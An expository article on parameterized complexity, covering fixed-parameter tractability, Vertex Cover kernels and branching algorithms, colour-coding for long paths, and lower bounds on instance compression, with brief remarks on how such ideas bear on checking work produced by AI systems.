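# Parameterized complexity: when problem structure makes solving and checking feasible

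## Measuring cost by a parameter as well as by input size

Parameterized complexity is a branch of computational complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory a computer needs to solve a problem. Classical complexity theory expresses these requirements as a function of the input size n alone. Parameterized complexity adds a parameter k, which measures some feature of the input's structure, such as the size of the solution sought or how closely a network resembles a tree. Rod Downey and Michael Fellows founded the field in the early 1990s, and its methods have since spread to areas including computational biology, computational geometry and the theory of voting.

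Inputs almost always have some structure, which is the reason to measure a problem by a second number as well as by its size. Downey's *A Basic Parameterized Complexity Primer* argues that in real life we always know something about a problem besides its size. For example, people run short queries on huge databases, and the structure of DNA is far from random. An analysis in terms of input size n alone has to cover the worst input of each size, including inputs that never occur in practice, so a problem can look intractable even when the instances people actually have are easy.

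### Feasibility and certificates

Computer scientists conventionally call a problem feasible if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning at most about n^c steps for an input of size n and some constant c. Downey (2012), in *A Parameterized Complexity Tutorial*, calls this a mathematical idealisation and traces it to Jack Edmonds and other pioneers of the 1960s. It worked well because the polynomial-time algorithms people found for natural problems mostly had small exponents.

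A certificate is extra information supplied with an answer that lets someone check the answer quickly. Checking an answer can be easier than finding one because the checker tests only one candidate, while the finder may have to search among exponentially many.

Graph colouring illustrates the gap between finding a solution and checking one. A graph is a set of points, called vertices, with lines, called edges, between some pairs of them. Suppose we want to know whether three colours are enough to colour the vertices so that no edge has the same colour at both ends. A graph with 10,000 vertices has 3^10,000 possible colourings, a number with 4,772 digits. But given a valid colouring as a certificate, an algorithm can check it by looking at each edge once. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose yes answers have certificates that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard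 if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP, and colouring with three colours is NP-hard. Whether such an algorithm exists is the question of whether P equals NP, which is still open, though most researchers expect the answer to be no.

### How cost can depend on k

A classical problem consists of an input and a question. A parameterized problem also specifies which aspect of the input is the parameter, so every instance has a parameter value, k.

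A problem with input size n and parameter k is fixed-parameter tractable, or FPT, if some algorithm solves every instance in time f(k)·n^c, where c does not depend on k and f is any computable function. The function f may grow very fast, but k never appears in the exponent of n. This product can also be bounded by a sum. If f(k) is at most n, the product is at most n^(c+1); otherwise, it is at most f(k)^(c+1). The running time is therefore at most n^(c+1) + f(k)^(c+1), and the explosive growth is confined to the term that does not involve n. In the announcement of a 2001 Dagstuhl seminar, *Parameterized Complexity*, Downey, Fellows and their co-organisers described the aim as confining the combinatorial explosion to an additive function of the parameter.

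XP contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in time n^g(k), which is polynomial for each fixed k but with an exponent that can grow with k. Gaspers (2019), in *Parameterized intractability*, describes it as "polynomial when k is a constant". Every FPT problem is in XP, but some XP problems are not in FPT. The proof that the two classes differ doesn't rely on any unproved conjecture, which is unusual in complexity theory.

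Some parameters do not even put a problem in XP. Graph colouring, with the number of colours as k, is NP-hard for every fixed k ≥ 3. An XP algorithm would solve the instances with k = 3 in time n^g(3), which is polynomial, so no such algorithm exists unless P equals NP.

### 2^k·n against n^k

Putting in numbers shows the practical difference between FPT and XP. An algorithm that tries every set of k elements out of n takes roughly n^k steps. An algorithm that makes k two-way choices, and does work proportional to n for each combination of choices, takes roughly 2^k·n. The step counts for an input of size n = 10,000 are as follows.

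| k | 2^k·n | n^k |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | 10^8 |
| 5 | 320,000 | 10^20 |
| 10 | about 10^7 | 10^40 |
| 20 | about 10^10 | 10^80 |

For n = 10,000, on a machine that performs a billion steps a second, both algorithms are fast enough at k = 2. At k = 5, the n^k algorithm needs about three thousand years. At k = 10, it needs about 3 × 10^23 years, while the 2^k·n algorithm finishes in a hundredth of a second. Doubling n doubles the running time of the 2^k·n algorithm, but at k = 10 it multiplies the running time of the n^k algorithm by 1,024. Downey gives a more extreme example from computational biology, in which the task is to select at most 50 points from a data set of 10^12. Trying all the possibilities means examining more than 10^535 sets.

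Yet for every fixed k both running times are polynomial. Somebody who asks only whether a problem with k = 10 has a polynomial-time algorithm gets the same answer, yes, for 10^7 steps and for 10^40. A university textbook chapter, *Fixed-Parameter Tractability*, gives this as the reason for the stricter definition: algorithms of the n^k kind are rarely useful unless k is very small. Exponents that no computer could cope with do turn up in published work. Sanjeev Arora's 1996 approximation scheme for the travelling salesman problem in the plane runs in polynomial time for any permitted error one cares to fix, and Downey works out the bound for an error of 20 percent as n^15,000. (Arora soon found a much faster scheme.)

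FPT has a similar weakness, because its definition allows f to be astronomically large. Downey accepts this criticism but replies, as Edmonds's followers did about polynomials, that the functions have mostly turned out manageable for natural problems, "at least until recently". This describes experience so far and doesn't guarantee that f will be manageable for the next problem. An FPT result is best read as a bound on how running time grows with n, and the size of f has to be looked up separately.

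Researchers came close to the distinction between FPT and XP well before it had a name. In *The Birth and Early Years of Parameterized Complexity*, Downey points to work in the 1980s by Moshe Vardi and others on database queries and on model checking, the automatic testing of a system against a formula that specifies its behaviour. These researchers saw that the cost falls sharply when the query or formula is fixed. According to Downey, they missed that the formula's length multiplies the cost of model checking but appears in the exponent in query evaluation. In 1989 Abrahamson, Ellis, Fellows and Mata published a framework that included a rough version of FPT, but Downey found its definitions very hard to work with.

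Downey met Fellows at a combinatorics conference in Palmerston North, New Zealand, in the first week of December 1990 and went home with a copy of that paper. After studying it for a few days, he thought of dropping the apparatus and simply studying pairs of an instance and a parameter. An e-mail from Fellows shows that the two had the basic definitions by 18 December. They had a draft by March 1991. A leading theory conference rejected it, and the founding papers came out from 1992 onwards. By October 2024, when 48 researchers met for a seminar on the subject, Fomin, Marx and colleagues could look back in *New Tools in Parameterized Complexity* on three decades of sorting problems into those that are fixed-parameter tractable and those that probably are not.

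### Which number to use as k

A problem can have many different parameters, and whether it is fixed-parameter tractable depends on which one is chosen. The natural choice for k is often the size of the solution. But k can also be the length of a specification, when a large system is tested against a short formula, the number of interacting components in a system, or the treewidth of a graph, which measures how close the graph is to being a tree.

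*Parameterized Analysis of Complexity* (Witteveen, 2020) uses the Clique problem as an example. The problem asks for a group of k people who all know one another in a social network of n people. Trying every group of k people takes about n^k steps, and researchers widely believe that no FPT algorithm exists for the problem. This is equivalent to conjecturing that W[1], the class of problems that reduce to Clique, is not contained in FPT.

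Now let k be the largest number of acquaintances that any one person has. A group that contains a given person consists of that person and some of their acquaintances, so an algorithm can try every subset of each person's acquaintances. There are at most 2^k subsets per person and n·2^k candidates in total, so the problem is FPT. In a network of 10,000 people, none of whom knows more than 20 others, that is about 10^10 candidates. A cruder algorithm uses only the fact that no group can have more than 21 members and tries every set of 21 people, which gives about 2 × 10^64 candidates. The same problem with the same parameter can therefore look like an XP problem or an FPT problem depending on the algorithm, so a slow algorithm alone is poor evidence that a parameter is a bad one.

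Because the parameter can be chosen so freely, some choices make a problem FPT without making it any easier. If k is the length of the input, for example, every decidable problem is FPT. A problem is decidable if some algorithm answers it correctly in finite time on every input. Let f(k) be the longest time that algorithm takes on an input of length k. This f is computable, because there are only finitely many inputs of length k and one can run the algorithm on all of them, counting steps. The algorithm therefore runs in time f(k)·n^c with c = 0, as the definition of FPT requires. This holds for three-colouring and even for problems that provably need exponential time or worse. An FPT running time is useful when k is small, but with this parameter k is small only when the input is tiny.

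Witteveen reaches the same result with a different parameter, the algorithm's running time on the given instance, and concludes that the analysis is "at least as much about parameterizations as it is about sets". Calling a problem fixed-parameter tractable gives almost no information unless the parameter is named.

A useful parameter has to be small on the instances that come up in practice. For example, compilers for Rust and Haskell work out the data types of variables with an algorithm that takes exponential time in the worst case. Programmers hardly ever notice, because the running time grows exponentially with how deeply a certain pattern nests in the code, and that pattern almost never nests deeply in real programs.

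Whether a parameter is small in practice has to be measured, and until recently nobody had done this systematically for graphs. *The Parameter Report* (Komusiewicz, Morawietz and colleagues, 2026) computed 21 popular parameters on 144 graphs from applications such as social networks, bioinformatics and route planning. The vertex cover number, which is the size of the smallest set of vertices that touches every edge, was often only a little below n/2. Treewidth was almost always below n/3 and often near n/10. On a graph of 300 vertices, an algorithm that takes 2^k steps for parameter value k would need 2^150 steps if k is n/2, which is infeasible, but only 2^30 if k is n/10, which takes about a second. Theorists had long preferred treewidth because it can never exceed the vertex cover number, and these measurements support that preference. Still, n/10 is not small in the sense the definition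 requires. If treewidth stayed at that fraction in a graph of 3,000 vertices, the algorithm would need 2^300 steps. The collection was deliberately limited to graphs of moderate size, so the measurements don't show how the fraction changes as graphs grow.

The other requirement is that somebody can recognise that the parameter is small. Input length trivially meets this requirement, so recognisability is not enough by itself, but more interesting parameters can fail it. Jörg Flum and Martin Grohe, who set out the main alternative to Downey and Fellows's framework, require that k be computable from the instance in polynomial time. Treewidth and the vertex cover number do not qualify unless P equals NP. However, computing either number is FPT with that number as the parameter, so an algorithm that exploits a small value can compute it first and still be FPT. In practice, this computation can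 still be slow. Komusiewicz and colleagues allowed up to 24 hours for each computation, and for 85 of the 144 graphs they failed to compute at least one of the 21 parameters.

Downey and Fellows instead supply k along with the instance, which Witteveen points out can make a "no" answer ambiguous. Suppose the input is a graph, a group size, and a claim that the graph has a vertex cover of at most k vertices. If the algorithm answers no, the graph may contain no group of that size, or the claim about k may be wrong.

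That ambiguity matters more when the party making a claim is also the one whose work is being checked. People increasingly rely on AI systems for work they could not easily do themselves. The AI system is then the generator, which produces an answer, and the checker is a person or program with fewer resources that must decide whether to accept it. Under the usual convention, checking is feasible if it takes polynomial time in the length of the output. Reading a 10,000-line program once meets that standard, but so does examining all of the roughly 10^33 combinations of ten lines in it for bad interactions. This raises the question of whether checking an AI's output is better described as easy when some parameter k is small than as possible in polynomial time. Such a description would have to name the feature of the output, or of its certificate, that makes checking easy when it is small, and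 the checker would need a way to confirm that it is small without trusting the generator.

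## Vertex Cover: a problem that a small parameter makes easy

Vertex Cover asks whether a graph has a set of at most k vertices that includes at least one end of every edge. The problem arises when conflicts have to be resolved by removing things. For example, if the vertices are measurements in a data set and the edges join pairs that contradict each other, deleting the k measurements in a vertex cover leaves the rest consistent. Vertex Cover is NP-complete, meaning that it is both in NP and NP-hard, and was one of the 21 problems in Richard Karp's original list of NP-complete problems. With k as the parameter, however, it is the standard example of a tractable problem. Fellows, Jaffke and colleagues (2018), in *What is Known About Vertex Cover Kernelization?*, call it the field's main "lab animal" because researchers try out new ideas on it first.

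### Branching on an uncovered edge

The simplest FPT algorithm uses the fact that every edge needs at least one of its two ends in the cover. The algorithm picks any uncovered edge, with ends u and v. It puts u in the cover, deletes u and its edges, and looks for a cover of the remaining graph with at most k − 1 vertices. If that fails, it tries v instead. A branch succeeds when no edges remain, and fails if edges remain after it has chosen k vertices. If every branch fails, the graph has no cover of at most k vertices, because a branch that chose only vertices from such a cover would have succeeded. With two options at each of at most k levels, there are at most 2^k branches. Computer scientists call this method a bounded search tree.

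Suppose a graph has six vertices, A to F, and k = 3. Vertex A has an edge to each of the other five, and three more edges form the path B–C–D–E. The algorithm might start with the edge A–B and choose A, which leaves only the path and two more choices. It then takes the edge B–C and chooses B, which leaves C–D and D–E and one more choice. It tries C first, but that leaves D–E uncovered with no choices left, so it backs up and tries D. D covers both remaining edges, so the answer is yes, with the cover A, B, D.

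For n = 10,000 and k = 20, there are about 4 × 10^61 sets of 20 vertices to try, but the search tree has at most 2^20 (about a million) branches and about two million nodes. If the graph has 50,000 edges and the algorithm reads all of them at every node, it takes about 10^11 steps, or under two minutes at a billion steps a second.

### Buss's rule and the idea of a kernel

The algorithm spends most of those two minutes rereading parts of the graph that it could have dealt with once, at the start. A kernel is an instance that has the same yes-or-no answer as the original, has size bounded by a function of k alone, and can be computed in polynomial time. Jonathan Buss found the first kernel for Vertex Cover, which appeared in print in 1993, several years before anyone formally defined kernels.

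Buss observed that a vertex with more than k edges must be in every cover of size k. A cover that leaves it out must include all its neighbours, and there are more than k of them. An algorithm can therefore add that vertex to the cover, delete it from the graph, reduce k by one, and repeat with the new k. It can also delete any vertex with no edges, since such a vertex covers nothing.

When neither step applies any more, each vertex has at most k edges, where k is now the number of vertices that can still be chosen. Any k vertices can cover at most k² edges, so if more than k² edges remain, the answer is no. Otherwise, the remaining graph is the kernel. If it has a cover of size k, each vertex outside the cover is a neighbour of one inside it, so at most k² vertices are outside the cover and the graph has at most k² + k vertices. If it has more, the answer is again no.

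In the example with k = 3, vertex A has five edges, more than k, so it must be in the cover. Deleting A leaves F without edges, so the algorithm removes F too. The kernel is the path B–C–D–E with k = 2, and its three edges are within the limit of 2² = 4. If the original graph also had the edges E–F and F–B, the five outer vertices would form a ring. A would still have to be in the cover, but deleting it would leave five edges. That exceeds the limit of four, so the algorithm would answer no without any branching.

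For the graph with 10,000 vertices and k = 20, Buss's kernel has at most 400 edges. Running the search-tree algorithm on this kernel takes fewer than 10^9 steps and less than a second.

### A kernel with 2k vertices

Linear programming, which minimises a sum subject to linear inequalities, gives a smaller kernel. Each vertex v gets a number x_v, which is 1 if v is in the cover and 0 if it isn't. Each edge between u and v requires x_u + x_v ≥ 1, and the goal is to minimise the sum of all the numbers. This is Vertex Cover in other notation, but if the numbers can also be fractions, an algorithm can find the minimum in polynomial time.

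George Nemhauser and Leslie Trotter proved that some smallest cover contains every vertex whose number is above ½ and no vertex whose number is below ½. The proof is an exchange argument. A vertex below ½ has only neighbours above ½, since the numbers on each edge must add up to at least 1. So we can take any smallest cover, remove its vertices below ½, add all the missing vertices above ½, and still have a cover. If the new cover were larger, we would have added more vertices than we removed. We could then lower the numbers of the added vertices slightly and raise those of the removed vertices by the same amount. This would satisfy all the inequalities with a smaller sum, which is impossible because the sum was already minimal.

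An algorithm can therefore choose the vertices above ½, discard those below ½ and keep only those at ½. If the sum exceeds k, the answer is no. Otherwise, at most 2k vertices remain, because each contributes ½ to a sum of at most k. For k = 20, at most 40 vertices remain, compared with up to 420 for Buss's kernel.

Buss's rule is still useful, even though the linear program guarantees a kernel with fewer vertices. On the graph with the ring, the linear program gives all six vertices the value ½. The sum is exactly 3, so the program neither removes a vertex nor detects that the answer is no. Fellows and colleagues list slightly smaller kernels, with 2k − c·log k vertices for any fixed c, but the number of edges probably cannot fall much below k², as the next section explains.

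### Every FPT problem has a kernel

A decidable problem is FPT exactly when it has a kernel, a result that Fellows and colleagues credit to Cai and co-authors. If a problem has a kernel, we can compute the kernel in polynomial time and then run any algorithm that decides the problem on it. The kernel's size depends only on k, so the time for this second step does too. Conversely, if an algorithm solves the problem in time f(k)·n^c, we can run it for n^(c+1) steps. If it finishes, we output a fixed tiny instance with the same answer. If it doesn't finish, then n^(c+1) is less than f(k)·n^c, so n is less than f(k), and the original instance is already small enough to be a kernel.

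This proof gives a kernel of size up to f(k), which is usually exponential in k. With the 2^k·n search tree, the bound for k = 20 is about a million, so the procedure may return our graph of 10,000 vertices unchanged. Getting a kernel of 40 vertices took a result specific to vertex covers.

### From 2^k to 1.2528^k

One faster algorithm branches on a vertex with at least three neighbours. Either the cover contains that vertex, which uses one of the k vertices allowed, or it contains all the vertex's neighbours, which uses at least three. When no such vertex remains, the graph consists of paths and cycles, which are easy to cover. The number of branches f(k) is therefore at most f(k−1) + f(k−3), which grows as about 1.4656^k.

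By 2010 Chen, Kanj and Xia had reduced the base to 1.2738 with a much longer case analysis, and their record stood for more than a decade. Harris and Narayanaswamy (2022), in *A faster algorithm for Vertex Cover parameterized by solution size*, lowered it to 1.25284. They measured progress by both k and the gap between k and the minimum of the linear program. An earlier algorithm was fast when this gap was small, so they looked for branching steps that reduce both k and the gap.

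The newest base is 1.25281, from *A Faster Randomized Algorithm for Vertex Cover* (Clinch, Gaspers and colleagues, 2025). A computer generated the branching rules by working through small local patterns, and the rules can choose at random. For example, a cover must contain at least three of any four vertices that are all joined to one another, so picking one of the four at random is right at least three times in four. Relying on this alone would give a base of about 1.3333. The gain over Harris and Narayanaswamy is tiny on general graphs but larger on graphs where no vertex has more than three edges. For those graphs, the base fell from 1.14416 to 1.13132, which makes the bound about three times smaller at k = 100.

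Downey and Fellows introduced the klam value to compare such algorithms. It is the largest k for which f(k) is at most 10^20, a number meant as a rough ceiling on the steps any computation could take. The definition uses running times of the form f(k) + n^c, with c at most 3, so that nobody can improve the value by moving work into the n^c term.

| Algorithm | f(k) | f(100) | Klam value |
|---|---|---|---|
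| Branching on an edge | 2^k | 1.3 × 10^30 | 66 |
| Branching on a vertex with three neighbours | 1.4656^k | 4 × 10^16 | 120 |
| Chen, Kanj and Xia | 1.2738^k | 3.2 × 10^10 | 190 |
| Harris and Narayanaswamy | 1.25284^k | 6.2 × 10^9 | 204 |
| Clinch and colleagues | 1.25281^k | 6.1 × 10^9 | 204 |

These figures leave out polynomial factors. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was refuted in October 2026. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) points out that this refutation implies a subexponential algorithm for Vertex Cover. No fixed base is therefore the best possible for large k.

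### What solvers manage in practice

The PACE challenge is a yearly competition for programs that solve problems from parameterized complexity, and Vertex Cover was one of its tracks in 2019. Dzulfikar, Fichte and Hecher (2019), in *The PACE 2019 Parameterized Algorithms and Computational Experiments Challenge*, describe choosing 200 graphs from 9,591 candidates, which included transport maps, social networks and graphs built from logical formulas. The graphs had between 153 and about 138,000 vertices. Each program had 30 minutes per graph to find a smallest cover, and the final ranking used 100 graphs the entrants had not seen. The winner solved 87 of them, the next two solved 77 and 76, and the fourth solved 34. The organisers had excluded every graph that a commercial solver could not solve in six hours, so these scores don't measure how often the programs would succeed on arbitrary graphs.

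*WeGotYouCovered* (Hespe, Lamm and colleagues, 2019), the winning team's paper, shows how much reduction rules helped. On the 100 public graphs, an existing solver for the Clique problem solved 30 by itself and 68 when the team applied reduction rules first. A Clique solver can be used here because the vertices outside a cover have no edges between them, so they form a clique once edges and non-edges are swapped. The full program, which added local search and branching, solved 82. On two graphs, however, the rules removed vertices but added edges, and the Clique solver could then no longer finish.

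Some of the covers were far larger than any klam value in the table. One graph had 60,541 vertices and a smallest cover of 12,190, and the reduction rules removed every vertex, leaving nothing to search. In a graph of 200 vertices with a smallest cover of 139, the rules removed no vertices, but the solver still finished. A third graph shrank from 57,316 vertices to 16,834, and no version of the program solved it. In these cases, the size of the reduced graph was a better guide to difficulty than k.

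The cover size k can be large merely because the graph is large. If a graph contains m edges that share no endpoints, every cover needs at least m vertices, even if the problem is otherwise easy on that graph. *Faster Parameterized Algorithms using Linear Programming* (2012) gives this as the motivation for taking the parameter to be the amount by which k exceeds such a lower bound.

PACE returned to covering problems in 2025 with Hitting Set, which generalises Vertex Cover from edges to sets of any size. Grobler and Siebertz report in *The PACE 2025 Parameterized Algorithms and Computational Experiments Challenge* that the two best exact solvers each solved 79 of 100 instances. When an instance was really a Vertex Cover problem, the winning team used methods similar to those of 2019, and the second-placed program could run the 2019 runner-up's solver on it.

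### Checking an answer with the help of a kernel

A claimed cover is easy to check by going through the edges once. Checking that no smaller cover exists is much harder. In 2025 the PACE organisers supplied verifiers that tested whether a solution was valid but not whether it was optimal. In 2019 the organisers could check optimality because they had picked only graphs whose smallest cover size they already knew.

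Reduction rules also make part of a "no" answer easy to check. Suppose a generator answers that a graph has no cover of size k and lists the reductions it used. The checker can verify each use of Buss's rule by counting the edges at one vertex. For the graph with the ring, the whole certificate is two counts. A has five edges, which is more than three, and five edges remain, which is more than four.

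Another reduction uses a crown, which consists of a set C of vertices with no edges among themselves and a set H that contains all their neighbours, where each vertex in H has an edge to its own separate partner in C. These partner edges share no endpoints, so any cover needs a different vertex for each of them. Choosing H uses no more vertices than that and covers every edge that touches C, so it is safe to add H to the cover and delete both sets. Finding a crown takes a matching algorithm, but checking one takes a single pass through the edges.

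The checker can count the remaining vertices and edges, so it doesn't have to rely on the generator for how much work is left. If the generator skips a reduction, the remaining graph is larger than necessary but still gives the right answer. The checker still has to search that graph itself or check a record of the generator's search, which can have up to 2^k branches. For k = 20, that is about a million branches, which a program can go through but a person could not by hand.

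*Kernelization, Proof Complexity and Social Choice* (Istrate, Bonchiş and Crãciun, 2021) turns this idea into a theorem about formal proofs in propositional logic. For Vertex Cover, a number of reductions proportional to k leads to a kernel, and each reduction has a polynomial-size proof of correctness. For every fixed k, "no" answers therefore have polynomial-size proofs. The paper's general bound on proof length still contains a term exponential in a polynomial of the kernel's size, which accounts for ruling out every possible solution to the kernel.

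## Long paths: a problem that cannot be shrunk to a small core

The k-Path problem asks whether a graph contains a simple path on k vertices, meaning a route along edges that visits k vertices without repeating any. If k is the number of vertices in the whole graph, this is the Hamiltonian Path problem, which is NP-complete. With k as the parameter, k-Path is FPT, like Vertex Cover. But k-Path almost certainly has no kernel of size polynomial in k, whereas Vertex Cover has one with 2k vertices.

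### Colour-coding

The problem is hard because the route cannot repeat vertices. If it could, an algorithm could extend it one edge at a time, storing only its current endpoint. Avoiding repeats also requires a record of which vertices have been used, and the number of possible sets grows roughly as n^k. *Color-coding* (Alon, Yuster and Zwick, 1994) shows how to keep a much shorter record.

The colour-coding algorithm gives each vertex one of k colours at random and looks for a path on k vertices whose colours are all different. Such a path cannot repeat a vertex, because that would repeat a colour. The algorithm therefore only has to remember which colours it has used, and there are just 2^k sets of colours.

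For each vertex v and each set C of colours, the algorithm records whether some path ends at v and uses every colour in C exactly once. If C contains only one colour, the answer is yes when v has that colour. For a larger set containing v's colour, the answer is yes if some neighbour of v has a "yes" for C minus v's colour. For example, if k = 3 and the vertices of the path A–B–C–D are red, blue, red and green, the algorithm rejects A–B–C but finds B–C–D. *Finding Diverse Trees, Paths, and More* (2020) gives the running time for one colouring as about 2^k·k times the number of vertices and edges.

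A random colouring misses a path if it gives two of the path's vertices the same colour. Of the k^k ways to colour k vertices, k! use every colour once, so a colouring succeeds with probability k!/k^k, which is greater than 1/e^k. About e^k random colourings are therefore enough to find an existing path with a probability of at least 63 percent, and a few times as many make a miss very unlikely. For k = 10, about 12,700 colourings give a 99 percent chance. Searching a graph with 10,000 vertices and 50,000 edges this way takes about 8 × 10^12 steps, or just over two hours at a billion steps a second. Trying every sequence of ten vertices would take about 10^40 steps.

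Every path the algorithm reports is real, and a checker can confirm it by following k − 1 edges. The algorithm can err only by answering "no" when a path exists. To remove this error, it can replace the random colourings with a fixed family in which every set of k vertices gets k different colours from at least one colouring. *Confronting Intractability via Parameters* (2011) describes such a family of about 6.4^k·n colourings, which gives a running time of 12.8^k times a polynomial in n.

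The general construction in the previous section therefore gives k-Path a kernel, but the bound on its size is also about 12.8^k. For k = 10 that is about 10^11, so the construction could return the 10,000-vertex graph unchanged. Bodlaender, Downey and colleagues (2007), in *On Problems without Polynomial Kernels*, regarded colour-coding as too slow for practical use and asked whether a polynomial kernel could make it fast enough. They found strong evidence that k-Path has no such kernel.

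### Many graphs side by side

Suppose we have t graphs with n vertices each and want to know whether at least one of them has a Hamiltonian path. We can treat them as one large graph, with no edges between them, and ask whether it has a path on n vertices. A path cannot cross from one original graph to another, so the large graph has such a path exactly when at least one of the original graphs has a Hamiltonian path. The large graph grows with t, but k, the number of vertices on the path, is still n.

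Now suppose k-Path had a kernel of at most k³ bits. Ten million graphs with 100 vertices each would together shrink to at most a million bits, or a tenth of a bit per graph. A summary that short is possible in principle, since the answer is only one bit, but the kernelization algorithm runs in polynomial time and so presumably cannot solve k-Path on the individual graphs. It would have to discard nearly all the information about them without first determining which one decides the answer.

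Bodlaender and colleagues built a general framework from this idea. An OR-composition combines many instances with the same k into one instance that is a "yes" exactly when at least one of them is, and its new parameter is at most polynomial in k. A distillation algorithm similarly combines instances without a parameter, but the size of its output is polynomial in n, the size of the largest instance, however many instances there are. Bodlaender and colleagues proved that an NP-complete problem with an OR-composition and a polynomial kernel also has a distillation algorithm. The algorithm groups the instances by k, then composes and shrinks each group separately. There are at most n groups, so the combined output is still polynomial in n.

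The framework applies to many problems that ask whether one graph contains another. It does not apply to Vertex Cover, because the cover sizes of separate graphs add up. Placing t graphs side by side makes k grow with t, so even a small kernel can store several bits about each graph.

### What such compression would imply

Bodlaender and colleagues conjectured that no NP-complete problem has a distillation algorithm. In *Infeasibility of instance compression and succinct PCPs for NP*, Lance Fortnow and Rahul Santhanam (2011) connected this conjecture to the established assumption that NP is not contained in the class coNP/poly. Their theorem concerns satisfiability (SAT), the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes a logical formula true. Under that assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can take a batch of formulas, each of size at most n, and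 compress the question of whether at least one is satisfiable to a length polynomial in n. This holds even if the compressed question belongs to a different problem, including an undecidable one.

The proof uses the compression algorithm to produce certificates that formulas are unsatisfiable. Suppose the algorithm compresses any batch of n-bit formulas to at most n² bits. It then has fewer than 2^t possible outputs, where t = n² + 1. If F of the n-bit formulas are unsatisfiable, they form F^t batches of t formulas, so some output y must come from more than (F/2)^t of these batches. Fewer than F/2 formulas could not form that many batches, so the batches that produce y include at least half of the unsatisfiable formulas.

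We put y in a table and repeat the argument with the formulas that y does not cover. We start with at most 2^n formulas, and each round at least halves the number left, so the table is complete after at most n + 1 rounds. To certify that a formula is unsatisfiable, a generator supplies t − 1 other formulas that compress together with it to a string in the table. The checker runs the compression and looks up the result. A satisfiable formula cannot pass, because any batch containing it has the answer yes and every string in the table has the answer no. For n = 1,000, the table has at most 1,001 strings of a million bits each and works for all 2^1,000 possible inputs.

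This is what it would mean for NP to be inside coNP/poly. The class coNP contains the problems whose "no" answers have certificates that a checker can verify in polynomial time. With "/poly", the checker also receives an advice string, like the table, of polynomial length that depends only on the input's length. Every NP problem would have short certificates for "no" as well as for "yes". Nobody knows how to certify in general that a graph has no Hamiltonian path without something like a record of an exhaustive search. The containment would also collapse the polynomial hierarchy, a series of complexity classes above NP, to its third level, which most researchers consider very unlikely.

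P = NP would imply this containment, but nobody has proved the converse, so the assumption behind these results is stronger than P ≠ NP. The assumption does not involve the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Refuting that hypothesis would not remove the limits on kernels, because a subexponential algorithm for satisfiability does not provide certificates of polynomial length.

### When every answer must be yes

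Some problems combine instances with AND instead of OR. For example, several graphs taken together as one graph have treewidth at most k exactly when each of them does. A polynomial kernel for computing treewidth would therefore compress the question of whether every instance in a batch has the answer yes. Bodlaender and colleagues suspected that such compression was also impossible, but they could not link this to any known assumption.

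The table argument fails here. If a batch compresses to a "no", at least one of its formulas is unsatisfiable, but the checker cannot determine which. A "yes" means that all the formulas are satisfiable, but satisfiable formulas already have short certificates.

The question remained open until 2012, when Drucker's *New Limits to Classical and Quantum Instance Compression* showed that AND-compression would also put NP inside coNP/poly. This holds even for an algorithm that only compresses t instances to slightly less than t/2 bits. An output that short can hardly depend on any single instance.

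Drucker used this to test a powerful prover who claims that an instance x is a "no". The checker starts with a batch of "yes" instances drawn from a suitable distribution, secretly decides at random whether to swap x in, and shows the prover only the compressed result. If x is a "no", swapping it in changes the answer, so the prover can tell whether the checker did so. If x is a "yes", the result looks almost the same either way, and the prover can do little better than guess. The method also applies to randomised compression that is right only slightly more than half the time, which Fortnow and Santhanam's argument did not cover. *AND-compression of NP-complete problems* (2014) later simplified the proof.

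### Sending bits to an all-powerful solver

The Vertex Cover kernel has at most 2k vertices, but it can have up to k(2k − 1) edges. For k = 20, recording which edges are present takes 780 bits. *Satisfiability Allows No Nontrivial Sparsification Unless The Polynomial-Time Hierarchy Collapses* (Dell and van Melkebeek, 2010) shows that, for any ε > 0, no polynomial-time algorithm can compress Vertex Cover to O(k^(2−ε)) bits unless NP is contained in coNP/poly.

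They proved this in a more general setting with two players. The first player holds the whole input but can compute only for polynomial time. The second has unlimited computing power but sees no part of the input. The two can exchange messages over many rounds, and at the end the first player must know the answer. Only the bits that the first player sends are counted. A kernel corresponds to the simplest case, in which the first player sends one compressed instance and the second replies yes or no. *In Praise Of Chalk Talks* (2013) describes Fortnow and Santhanam's theorem similarly, with a man called Bob who can send only n² bits to an all-knowing alien.

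The second player's replies need not count toward the total communication because they depend only on the bits it has received. The number of possible conversations is therefore at most the number of possible bit sequences from the first player, and the table argument works with conversations in place of compressed outputs.

To apply that argument, Dell and van Melkebeek had to combine many instances without making the graph too large. They worked with Clique, which is equivalent to Vertex Cover once edges and non-edges are swapped. Each of their instances has s small groups of vertices and asks for a clique with one vertex from every group. They placed each instance's groups along its own straight line in a grid with s columns, one group per column. Two lines meet in at most one point, so no two instances share an edge, and about √t rows are enough for t instances.

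Edges from different instances could still form a false clique. In three neighbouring columns, such a clique would form a triangle in which one side's slope is the average of the other two slopes. Dell and van Melkebeek therefore allowed only slopes from a set in which no number lies halfway between two others. Such sets can be almost as large as the full range, so the grid hardly grows. The combined graph has about s·√t vertices, so a protocol that sent n^(2−ε) bits on graphs with n vertices would need less than one bit per instance once t is large enough.

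The theorem implies that a weak checker cannot always consult a strong solver using short questions. In the worst case, the checker must send about k² bits for Vertex Cover, however powerful the solver is and however long its replies are. For k-Path, no number of bits polynomial in k is always enough. The theorem still holds if the checker receives polynomial-length hints on how to shrink a "no" instance, as long as a bad hint can never turn a "yes" into a "no".

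However, the theorem limits the number of bits sent, not the work of checking, and sending more bits is often easy. A full description of a graph with 10,000 vertices takes only about 50 million bits, or six megabytes. The bound also does not apply when the solver already has the input, as an AI system does when it generated the work or takes part in a debate about it. In the model, the solver never lies. A checker who cannot trust the solver must send at least as many bits and also confirm the replies.

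Dell and van Melkebeek also derived a lower bound on the length of certificates that a checker can spot-check. Such a certificate, called a probabilistically checkable proof, is written so that reading a few randomly chosen bits exposes a false claim with a fixed probability. For a formula with n variables and three variables in each clause, an ordinary certificate has n bits, one for the value of each variable. Under the same assumption, a spot-checkable certificate cannot be as short as O(n^(3−ε)) bits. For n = 1,000, ignoring constant factors, the generator would have to write a billion bits instead of a thousand so that the checker could read only a few.

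### Many small instances, or an approximate answer

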